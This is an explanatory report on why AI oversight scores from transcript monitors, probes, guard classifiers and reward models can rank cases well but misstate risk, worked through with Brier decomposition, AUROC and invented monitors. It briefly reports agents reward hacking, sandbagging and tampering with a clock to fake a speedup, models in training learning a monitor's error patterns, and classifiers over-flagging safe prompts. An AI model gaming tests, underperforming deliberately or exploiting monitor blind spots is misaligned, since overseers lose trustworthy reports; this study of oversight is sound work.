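# Oversight scores that rank cases well but misstate the level of risk

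## Monitors, classifiers and reward models as sources of scores

An oversight score is an automated tool's numerical rating of how suspicious an AI system's action or a user's request is. Developers rely on these scores because AI systems produce far more text than people can read. A high score may block a request or send a record of the system's actions to a human reviewer. Developers also score the quality of answers to pick the best of several and to train new models.

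A score ranks a case relative to others and also implies an absolute level of risk. The ranking is good when harmful cases tend to score higher than harmless ones. The level is right when, for example, about nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are harmful. A tool can rank cases very well while overstating every risk tenfold, and it can also state risks correctly while barely separating harmful cases from harmless ones.

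Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists, uses "reliability" for the agreement between forecast values and what then happens, and "resolution" for a forecast's ability to sort events into groups with different outcomes. According to the site, a forecast can have resolution even when its values are wrong. The Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts, has a separate component for each property.

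### What the tools read and return

A monitor reviews what an AI system does, often by reading the transcript of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. In the usual arrangement inside AI companies, described in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a separate model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and flags the suspicious ones, then human reviewers examine those and decide how to respond. By November 2026 such monitors had become the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

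The score often comes from asking a language model for a number. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, split each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor knew the task, and asked a language model for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The monitors in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) return a suspicion score from 0 to 1, along with a category, an explanation and the events that support it. The paper labels this score "uncalibrated", which is accurate because nothing in this kind of set-up ties a 7, or a 0.7, to a particular frequency of misconduct.

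Other monitors use the model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Probes add little computation, since the model has already produced the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini, Google's main AI model. In the simplest version, a score above one threshold triggers a countermeasure. Another version uses two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, acts on those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a larger language model to judge. Passing about 8% of cases to the larger model gave fewer errors than using either the probe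 or the larger model alone, though the error bars were wide.

Developers also use these tools in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human response. Each layer has to handle the output of the one below it, so a single transcript may receive several scores on different scales.

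A safety classifier, or guard model, has the narrower task of rating a user's request or a model's response for breaches of a policy. *Llama Guard*, by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023), introduced an influential early design. The model receives the policy as a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories. Before producing a word, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the probability of the first word of the verdict serves as the score. *TWGuard* (2026) still follows this protocol. The score measures how likely the classifier is to output "unsafe". It is easily mistaken for a probability of harm, but only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether the two agree.

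Commercial services often return coarser scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that off-the-shelf services often gave labels such as low, medium and high, or integers such as 0 to 7, which had to be mapped to numbers before the tools could be compared. The Gemini API has four levels, from negligible to high, which represent the probability that content is unsafe but not how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of "The robot punched me", which might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up" even though a reader might find the latter more severe. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters* assign a separate score for severity. This report uses "level" to refer only to probability.

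Blocking is the most direct use of a score. *Undercurrent* (2026) is software that runs probes while a model generates text. In a demonstration with a threshold of 0.5, a friendly message about a recipe scored 0.025 and generation went ahead. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the model after a single token (a word or part of one). *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla that refuses a request if its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review if the classifier is too uncertain which category fits, and otherwise allows it. The developers chose 0.43 to catch unsafe prompts without stopping too many safe ones, so the threshold alone doesn't show that they considered a 43% risk intolerable. In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI also suggests acting against accounts that submit flagged content.

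A reward model reads a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number for the answer's quality, so here a higher score is better. Developers commonly train it on comparisons in which people choose between two answers to the same prompt. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. Some reward models learn instead from outcomes, such as whether a piece of code passed its tests. A developer can generate sixteen answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores as the reward in training, which makes the model being trained more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If a reward model was trained only on comparisons, a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own, because adding 100 to every score would leave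 every comparison unchanged.

Monitors can also be used in training to penalize reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task to collect reward without doing the work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives an example with a simulated monitor that is 90% accurate and errs at random. With this monitor, hacking earns an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. Real monitors of equal or higher accuracy suppressed hacking no better than the simulated ones, and sometimes worse, because a model in training can learn the pattern in a real monitor's mistakes.

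### Rates, order and level in small counts

*Forecast verification* illustrates the basic rates with a made-up year of rain forecasts. Rain fell on 105 of 365 days. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days and was right on 82 of them.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 105 of 365 days, or 29%. The detection rate is the share of events that the forecaster caught, here 82 of the 105 rainy days, or 78%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster raised an alarm, here 38 of the 260 dry days, or 15%. This is easily confused with the share of alarms that were false, which is 38 of 120, or 32%. For oversight tools, harmful cases take the place of rainy days, and flags take the place of rain forecasts.

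The base rate depends on the collection of cases, not on the tool that scores them. Of the 13,997 prompts in the data that Inan and colleagues assembled for Llama Guard, 6,769 were in an unsafe category, a base rate of 48%. Nobody should expect that rate in ordinary traffic. METR warns that the share of misconduct in its own collection of 10,919 transcripts does not show how common misconduct is, because its staff looked for examples and prompted models to produce more. The base rate also depends on how a positive case is defined. *Hacking or Just Failing?* counts an attempt to cheat as a positive case even if the attempt failed, and a stricter definition would produce fewer positive cases.

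The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common the misbehavior is, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates given in published results. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors detected 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test with newer models in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, and the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor with an 87% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reads 10,000 transcripts. If 100 contain reward hacking, it flags 87 of those and 495 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. If 1,000 contain reward hacking, it flags 870 of those and 450 harmless ones, so about two flags in three are correct.

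Both rates also depend on where the operator sets the threshold. To compare tools without choosing one, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

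where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. In words, it is the chance that the harmful case scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Take two harmful cases with scores 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones with 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The 0.8 wins all three of its pairs. The 0.4 loses to 0.6, ties with 0.4 and beats 0.1, for one and a half. The AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

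Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the order of every pair unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.75, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on their level.

Calibration describes whether a score gets the level of risk right. A score is calibrated if, of the cases given probability p, a share p turn out harmful. If a forecaster announces a 20% chance of rain on 50 days, it should rain on about ten of them; rain on 25 would mean the forecasts were far too low. A calibrated score can still fail to distinguish between cases. If it rains on 29% of the days in a year, a forecaster who announces 29% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Every pair of days would be tied, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

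Real monitors can also rank cases well while misstating the level of risk. The best of METR's monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Yet METR describes its monitors as "often poorly calibrated", since they seldom used the values between 0 and 10. In one run, an agent asked to speed up some code instead tampered with the clock to make the code seem a thousand times faster. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a 0. One miss is little evidence about how well a monitor ranks hundreds of transcripts, but it is enough to show that a score of 0 can't mean a probability of zero.

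### Two invented monitors

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 agent transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 1%. Two monitors score every transcript. Monitor A has three possible scores and Monitor B has two.

| Monitor | Score | Transcripts | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| A | 0.5 | 800 | 32 | 768 | 4% |
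| A | 0.1 | 9,000 | 8 | 8,992 | 0.09% |
| B | 0.03 | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 | 3% |
| B | 0.005 | 8,000 | 40 | 7,960 | 0.5% |

Pairing each of the 100 harmful transcripts with each of the 9,900 harmless ones gives 990,000 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful transcript scores higher and as 0.5 if the two tie. Under Monitor A, a harmful transcript at 0.9 scores higher than 9,760 harmless ones and ties with 140, which adds 9,830 to the total. One at 0.5 scores higher than 8,992 and ties with 768, adding 9,376. One at 0.1 ties with 8,992 and scores higher than none, adding 4,496. The total is 60 × 9,830 + 32 × 9,376 + 8 × 4,496 = 925,800, and dividing by 990,000 gives an AUROC of 0.935.

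For Monitor B, each harmful transcript scored 0.03 ranks above 7,960 harmless ones and ties with 1,940, which gives 8,930 points, counting each tie as half. Each harmful transcript scored 0.005 ties with 7,960, which gives 3,980 points. The total is 60 × 8,930 + 40 × 3,980 = 695,000, for an AUROC of 0.702.

Monitor A therefore ranks the transcripts much better than B. If the company flags only the transcripts that get each monitor's top score, both monitors catch 60 of the 100 harmful ones, but A also flags 140 harmless transcripts (a false-alarm rate of 1.4%), while B flags 1,940 (19.6%).

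Although A ranks the transcripts better, B states the level of risk more accurately. If A's 0.9 were a probability, 180 of those 200 transcripts would be harmful, but only 60 are, or 30%. Of the transcripts A scores at 0.5, 4% are harmful, and of those at 0.1, fewer than one in a thousand are, so A's lowest score overstates the risk by the largest factor, more than a hundred. B's scores match the actual rates, since 3% of the transcripts at 0.03 are harmful, and 0.5% of those at 0.005.

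Which monitor is better depends on how the company will use the scores. A reviewer with time to open 200 transcripts needs only the order of the scores to choose which ones to read. A manager deciding whether the risk in one particular transcript justifies halting a project needs the score itself to be accurate.

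## Separating errors of level from errors of order

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a new score in 1950. Under the existing schemes, forecasters could sometimes get a better score by announcing something other than what they expected, because working out how to exploit the scheme was often easier than predicting the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) had forecasters state probabilities and scored each one by squaring its difference from the outcome, which was 1 for rain and 0 for no rain.

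Hedging doesn't pay under this rule. If the chance of rain is p and the forecaster announces x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

Only the last part depends on x, and it is zero when x = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest forecast does at least as well on average as any other, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse on average. Brier added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so the figures in the 1950 paper are twice those of the modern Brier score, which includes only the penalty for the event.

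The same paper contains an early example of forecasts with good order but wrong levels. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when the forecaster gave a probability below 20%. In the next four bands, the highest of which was 80–100%, it rained 10%, 29%, 40% and 50% of the time. Rain became more common with every band, but it rained only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to "adjust his scale".

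The average penalty alone would not have shown this, because misstating the chance of rain and failing to tell wet days from dry ones both raise it. Sanders, another meteorologist, separated the two errors in 1963, and in 1973 Allan Murphy published the three-term version that forecasters still use.

### Murphy's three terms

Murphy's formula is

Brier = REL − RES + UNC

It applies to a tool that gives only K different scores. Let P_k be the k-th score, n_k the number of cases that receive it, and o_k the number of those that turn out harmful. Let N be the number of cases altogether and ō the base rate. The harm rate at the k-th score is then f_k = o_k / n_k, and

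REL = Σ (n_k / N)(f_k − P_k)²

RES = Σ (n_k / N)(f_k − ō)²

UNC = ō(1 − ō)

REL, the reliability term, is the average squared gap between each score and the harm rate observed at that score. Despite the name, a high value is bad, and a calibrated tool has a REL of zero. RES, the resolution term, is the average squared gap between those harm rates and the base rate. It is zero when harm is equally common at every score, which means the scores don't separate the cases. UNC, the uncertainty term, depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every tool that scores the same cases.

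Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one by comparing three forecasts for the same cases. The issued forecast, p, consists of the tool's own scores. The recalibrated forecast, q, replaces each score with the harm rate observed at it. The constant forecast, r, gives every case the base rate. Writing B for the Brier score of each,

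B(p) = [B(p) − B(q)] − [B(r) − B(q)] + B(r)

This equation holds for any three numbers, since everything on the right side except B(p) cancels. We still need to prove that the three brackets are REL, RES and UNC.

Take the cases that share one particular score, a share f of which are harmful, and give them all the same number c. Their average squared error is

f(1 − c)² + (1 − f)c² = f(1 − f) + (f − c)²

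which is the identity that made hedging useless. The recalibrated forecast sets c = f, so its error is f(1 − f). The issued forecast sets c = P, and its error is larger by (f − P)². Averaging that excess over all the cases gives REL. The constant forecast sets c = ō, its excess is (f − ō)², and averaging gives RES. For UNC, apply the identity to the whole collection, whose harm rate is ō, again with c = ō. The squared part vanishes and ō(1 − ō) remains.

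REL is the improvement that perfect recalibration would bring. RES is the margin by which the recalibrated tool would outperform a forecast that assigns the base rate to every case.

Monitor A gives 2% of the transcripts a score of 0.9, 8% a score of 0.5 and the rest 0.1, so

REL = 0.02(0.30 − 0.9)² + 0.08(0.04 − 0.5)² + 0.90(0.0009 − 0.1)² = 0.0330

RES = 0.02(0.30 − 0.01)² + 0.08(0.04 − 0.01)² + 0.90(0.0009 − 0.01)² = 0.0018

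With a base rate of 1%, UNC is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The same calculations for the other forecasts give the following results, with small differences due to rounding.

| Forecast | REL | RES | UNC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, as issued | 0.0330 | 0.0018 | 0.0099 | 0.0410 |
| Monitor A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0099 | 0.0081 |
| Monitor B | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| Constant 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

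Before recalibration, A's Brier score is about four times as bad as that of someone who gives every transcript a 1% risk without reading any. About half of A's REL comes from the 800 transcripts it scored at 0.5. After recalibration, A has the best Brier score in the table.

B's score of 0.0098 is barely better than the constant forecast's 0.0099, though it is much lower than A's 0.0410. Meteorologists avoid judging a forecast without a baseline by using the Brier skill score, the share of a reference forecast's error that a forecast removes. With the constant forecast as the reference, the skill score is 0.01 for B, 0.18 for the recalibrated A and −3.1 for A as issued.

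A constant forecast can be highly accurate when events are rare. Of the 2,803 tornado forecasts that Finley published in 1884, 96.6% were correct, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. The table in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, also shows that Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, whereas the constant forecast would have missed them all.

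Siegert recommends using as the reference whatever forecast people would fall back on without the one being tested, which isn't always the base rate. Siegert's example uses 27 years of European summer temperatures and a score related to the Brier score but suited to quantities rather than yes-or-no events. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the long-run spread of temperatures, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer, because that simple forecast already captured much of the warming trend. For a monitor, the fallback might be a keyword filter that the company already runs.

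### What relabelling can change

Applying a strictly increasing rule to A's scores changes their values but not their order. Squaring is one such rule, and it turns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The AUROC is still 0.935 because every pair of transcripts keeps its order. RES and UNC also stay the same because the group sizes and harm rates do not change. For example, the same 200 transcripts share the top score, and 60 of them are still harmful. Only REL depends on the scores P_k, and it falls from 0.0330 to 0.0088, which lowers the Brier score to 0.0169.

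*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) concludes that recalibration can reduce only the reliability term. Any further gain requires a score that keeps more of the information in the case. In the paper's example, half of all cases have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk, and a tool gives every case 50%. The tool is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, and 0.16 of that comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds of case. Recalibration can't remove that 0.16, because it would still give every case the same score. Monitor B is in nearly the same position.

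A rule that merges scores does more damage. If A's 0.9 and 0.5 both become 0.7, the score no longer separates the 200 transcripts with a 30% harm rate from the 800 with a 4% rate, and RES falls by more than half, from 0.0018 to 0.0007. The AUROC falls only from 0.935 to 0.914. This is why the invariance holds for strictly increasing rules, and why Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add "up to ties" when they extend it to rules that may give different scores the same value.

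RES also doesn't measure whether higher scores go with higher risk. If A's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 were swapped, the safest transcripts would get the highest score and the AUROC would drop to 0.065, but RES would still be 0.0018. A classifier that gave every harmful case a 0 and every harmless case a 1 would have the highest possible RES, because all cases with the same score would have the same outcome. A high RES is therefore evidence of good order only if harm rates rise with the scores, which is easy to check.

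### Resolution, discrimination, sharpness and AUROC

Resolution is how much the rate of harm differs between transcripts grouped by score. At A's three scores, 30%, 4% and 0.09% of the transcripts are harmful. Discrimination is how much the scores differ when transcripts are grouped by whether they are harmful. A gives its top score to 60% of the harmful transcripts and 1.4% of the harmless ones. *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a guide from DTC, a US centre that tests weather models, therefore treats discrimination as the inverse of resolution.

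AUROC measures discrimination, so the base rate doesn't affect it. Suppose a company tests A on a collection in which half the transcripts are harmful, and the distribution of scores within the harmful and harmless groups is the same as before. The AUROC is still 0.935, but the harm rates at the three scores now run from 8% to 98%, and RES rises from 0.0018 to 0.175. Dividing by UNC doesn't make the two RES figures comparable, since RES rises from 18% of UNC to 70%. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove in general that reweighting the two classes leaves AUROC unchanged, while the Brier score changes with the base rate. RES on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to RES in ordinary traffic, even if the tool ranks equally well in both.

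AUROC and RES also give different weight to different parts of the ranking. Every pair of a harmful and a harmless transcript counts equally towards AUROC, and in 91% of A's pairs the harmless transcript is one of those scored 0.1. But 92% of A's RES comes from the top 200 transcripts. This is why merging the two upper scores lowered RES a lot but AUROC only slightly.

Sharpness is how far a tool's scores lie from the base rate, towards 0 or 1, regardless of outcomes. Monitor A is much sharper than B, whose scores all stay close to 1%, but A's sharpness is largely unjustified. In a calibrated tool, the scores equal the harm rates and so spread out as far as the harm rates do, which makes sharpness and resolution the same. In any other tool the two can differ. Squaring A's scores, for example, changed its sharpness but not its resolution.

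Writers often use these words interchangeably. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, mentions in a footnote that the resolution term is also called sharpness. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the part of the Brier score that remains after recalibration. That part is 0.0081 for A, and lower is better, which is the opposite of the usual sense. Readers should check the formula when a paper uses one of these terms.

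### Reliability diagrams and the trouble with bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed harm rate at each score against the score. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that the tool overstates the risk, and points above it show that the tool understates it. All three of A's points lie below the diagonal, at (0.1, 0.0009), (0.5, 0.04) and (0.9, 0.30). B's two points lie on the diagonal, but so close together in the bottom left corner that they are hard to tell apart.

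In the reliability diagram, Murphy's REL and RES are averages that weight each point by its number of cases. REL is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and RES is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. A flat curve therefore means little resolution. The points don't show how many cases they represent, so analysts usually add a histogram of the scores.

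Monitors A and B each give only a few distinct scores, but a probe may give every transcript a different one. Each group would then contain a single case, with a harm rate of 0 or 1, so the recalibrated forecast would be perfect. RES would equal UNC and REL would equal the entire Brier score, whether the probe was good or useless. Analysts avoid this by sorting the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treating each bin as one score.

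When scores are grouped into bins, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the sum needs two more terms, one for the variance of the scores within each bin and one for their covariance with the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Stephenson and colleagues add the two extra terms to resolution, whereas Siegert's method of score differences includes them in reliability, so the two methods can divide the same Brier score differently.

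The same mismatch appears in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents. It sorts 350 predictions per agent into ten bins, and the sum of its terms differs from the directly computed Brier score by up to about 0.002. An error of that size hardly matters on a balanced test set, like the one in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), where UNC is 0.25. It could be serious for rare harm, since A's entire RES is 0.0018.

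Ten equal bins would also hide B's ability to separate higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, because its two scores, 0.03 and 0.005, both fall in the lowest bin. Its RES becomes zero, and B looks identical to the constant forecast. Equal bins are too coarse near zero, where a well-calibrated monitor for rare misconduct will put most of its scores.

A small change in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew the diagram for one set of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different curves. Their alternative, CORP, doesn't require choosing bins. It assumes instead that the true risk never falls as the score rises.

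The procedure sorts the cases by score and looks for any group with a lower harm rate than the group just below it. It merges the two and repeats until the rates never fall as the score rises. For example, if a harmless case scores 0.1, one harmful and one harmless case score 0.4, a harmless case scores 0.6 and a harmful one scores 0.8, the harm rates are 0, 1/2, 0 and 1. Because the rate drops from 1/2 to 0, the procedure merges the cases at 0.4 and 0.6 into one group of three, with a rate of 1/3. The final rates are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the merged group is in effect a bin whose boundaries depend on the data.

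These rates are the recalibrated forecast q in Siegert's comparison. The differences give a miscalibration term in place of REL and a discrimination term in place of RES. The terms add up exactly, are never negative, and equal Murphy's terms whenever the observed harm rates already rise with the score, as they do for A and B. A classifier that ranks everything backwards gets a discrimination term of zero, because all its cases end up in one group. This is more sensible than the maximum RES it would otherwise get.

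CORP diagrams can also include a band that shows how far a calibrated tool's curve would typically stray from the diagonal by chance. The band matters when harm is rare, because a point on the curve may depend on only a handful of harmful cases. The band is calculated on the assumption that cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which would be doubtful if several cases were chunks of one transcript.

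*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to solar flare forecasts, and two of the forecasters resemble Monitors A and B. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. Trinity's forecasts were better at separating days with flares from days without them, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.730 and a discrimination term of 0.052 against 0.035, but they misstated the level of risk more, with a miscalibration term of 0.034 against 0.007. Perfect recalibration would bring Trinity's Brier score to about 0.16 and the Korean agency's to about 0.18, reversing their ranking.

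### Expected calibration error and confidence in a verdict

Machine-learning researchers often report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps between scores and harm rates without squaring them:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |f_k − P_k|

Here P_k is the average score in the k-th bin. Monitor A has an ECE of 0.138. Monitor B and the constant forecast both have an ECE of zero, since ECE does not measure order. REL squares the gaps, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The 9,000 transcripts at 0.1, where the gap is about 0.1, account for 65% of A's ECE but only 27% of its REL.

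Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from binned scores, so it depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) quote a warning that this choice lets an analyst "fudge results", knowingly or not, and recommend using the miscalibration term of the Brier score instead.

A published expected calibration error (ECE) may measure how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, rather than how well its scores match the risk of harm. For classifiers that choose among categories, researchers commonly compute ECE by comparing the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the category it chose, with how often that choice is right. A guard that gives a request a 10% chance of being unsafe then counts as 90% confident that the request is safe.

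| Verdict | Score | Confidence | Requests | Correct verdicts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.9 | 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Safe | 0.1 | 90% | 9,000 | 8,500 | 5.6% |

The monitor's confidence is always 90%, and 9,000 of its 10,000 verdicts are correct, so the ECE of its confidence is exactly zero. Yet a request with a score of 0.9 has only an even chance of being harmful. The ECE is zero because the calculation pools both verdicts, and the many correct "safe" verdicts offset the poor "unsafe" ones. The ECE is 0.08 when computed from the risk of harm. Prati and Johari make the general point that scoring the positive class alone differs from pooling both classes. Anyone deciding whether to block a request needs to know how well the risk is calibrated.

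For Monitor A, the two readings even give opposite results. A score of 0.9 or 0.1 implies 90% confidence in the verdict. Monitor A gives one of these scores to 9,200 transcripts, and about 98% of those verdicts are right. It therefore looks underconfident, although it overstates the risk of harm at every score.

### Other proper scores

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, divides into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, with a different measure of distance in place of the squared gap. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to what happened, and its distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With natural logarithms, A as issued scores 0.185, the constant forecast 0.056, B 0.052 and the recalibrated A 0.032, which is the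 same order as under the Brier score.

The two rules differ most on claims of certainty. The Brier penalty for a single case is never more than 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite when an event occurs that the forecaster had declared impossible. The Korean flare forecasts have an infinite logarithmic score for this reason. METR's monitor gave a 0 to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock, so it would also have an infinite logarithmic score if that 0 were read as a probability.

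Bröcker also states that one tool has at least as much resolution as another by every strictly proper score if someone with only the first tool's scores could imitate the second tool's performance by adding randomness. Monitors A and B meet this condition, with A as the first tool. Marking a random 63.9% of the transcripts that A scores at 0.9 or 0.5, and a random 15.1% of those it scores at 0.1, produces a set with, on average, about 60 harmful and 1,940 harmless transcripts, the same numbers as B's top group. B therefore has no more resolution than A by any strictly proper score. Its advantage comes entirely from its more accurate risk levels, which A could also have after recalibration.

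## Why safety classifiers misstate risk, and by how much

Most safety classifiers are language models, and their scores come from the probabilities of two words. Those probabilities match the frequency of harm only if training made them match, and only for cases like the ones in training.

### From two words to a score

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. To score a request, developers usually take the logits of two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give a formula for any set of labels. With two labels it becomes

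score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

where u is the logit of "unsafe" and s that of "safe". Only the difference u − s matters. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe".

A score calculated only from the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" can look more definite than it is. If a model gives "unsafe" a 2% chance of coming next and "safe" a 1% chance, the score is 0.67, even though there is a 97% chance that the next word is neither.

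Supervised training gives the score some connection to risk. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples and penalise it with the logarithmic score, or cross-entropy. That rule is strictly proper, so the classifier does best on average by giving a group of similar examples a score equal to the share that annotators labelled unsafe. That share depends on the training data and the annotators' policy, not on how often harm occurs in the traffic that the classifier later scores.

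A general-purpose model that nobody trained as a safety classifier lacks even this connection. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read images and text whether inputs were safe, wording the question in 15 ways but keeping the task and labels the same. The standard deviation of a single input's score across the wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An input's risk can't depend on how the operator phrases the question, so most of those scores must be wrong if read as probabilities. For two of the models, the wording with the best logarithmic score on the development data also ranked inputs worse than chance in evaluation.

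Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found a similar weakness in text models that answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it alone. Swapping the letters cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous.

### A different mix of cases

Developers often train and test classifiers on datasets in which about half the cases are harmful, as in the data for the original Llama Guard and Hu's test set. Harm is usually much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a score calibrated on such a test set will overstate the risk there.

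The size of the error is easiest to work out in odds. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm at a score = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a harmful case gets that score than a harmless one does. Suppose the harmful cases in the new traffic resemble those in the test set, and so do the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio then stays the same and only the base-rate odds change, so

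new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If half the cases in a test set are harmful, the odds that a case is harmful are 1 before considering its score. In new traffic where 1% of cases are harmful, those odds are 1/99, so the odds at every score fall by a factor of 99. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 on the test set but odds of 1 in the new traffic, which is a 50% risk. For a score of 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 9/99, which is a risk of about 8%.

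Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.99 to 9.9% of harmful cases and 0.1% of harmless ones. If half of 100,000 cases are harmful, 4,950 harmful and 50 harmless cases get that score, so 99% of the cases with that score are harmful. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 are harmful, 99 harmful and 99 harmless cases get that score, so the share that is harmful falls to 50%.

The table gives the true risk for a classifier calibrated on data where half the cases were harmful. The 7% column is close to the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a public chatbot, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

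| Score | Risk if 7% are harmful | Risk if 1% are harmful | Risk if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 88% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Dividing all the odds by 99 is the same as subtracting 4.6 from every logit difference. This lowers every risk estimate but keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

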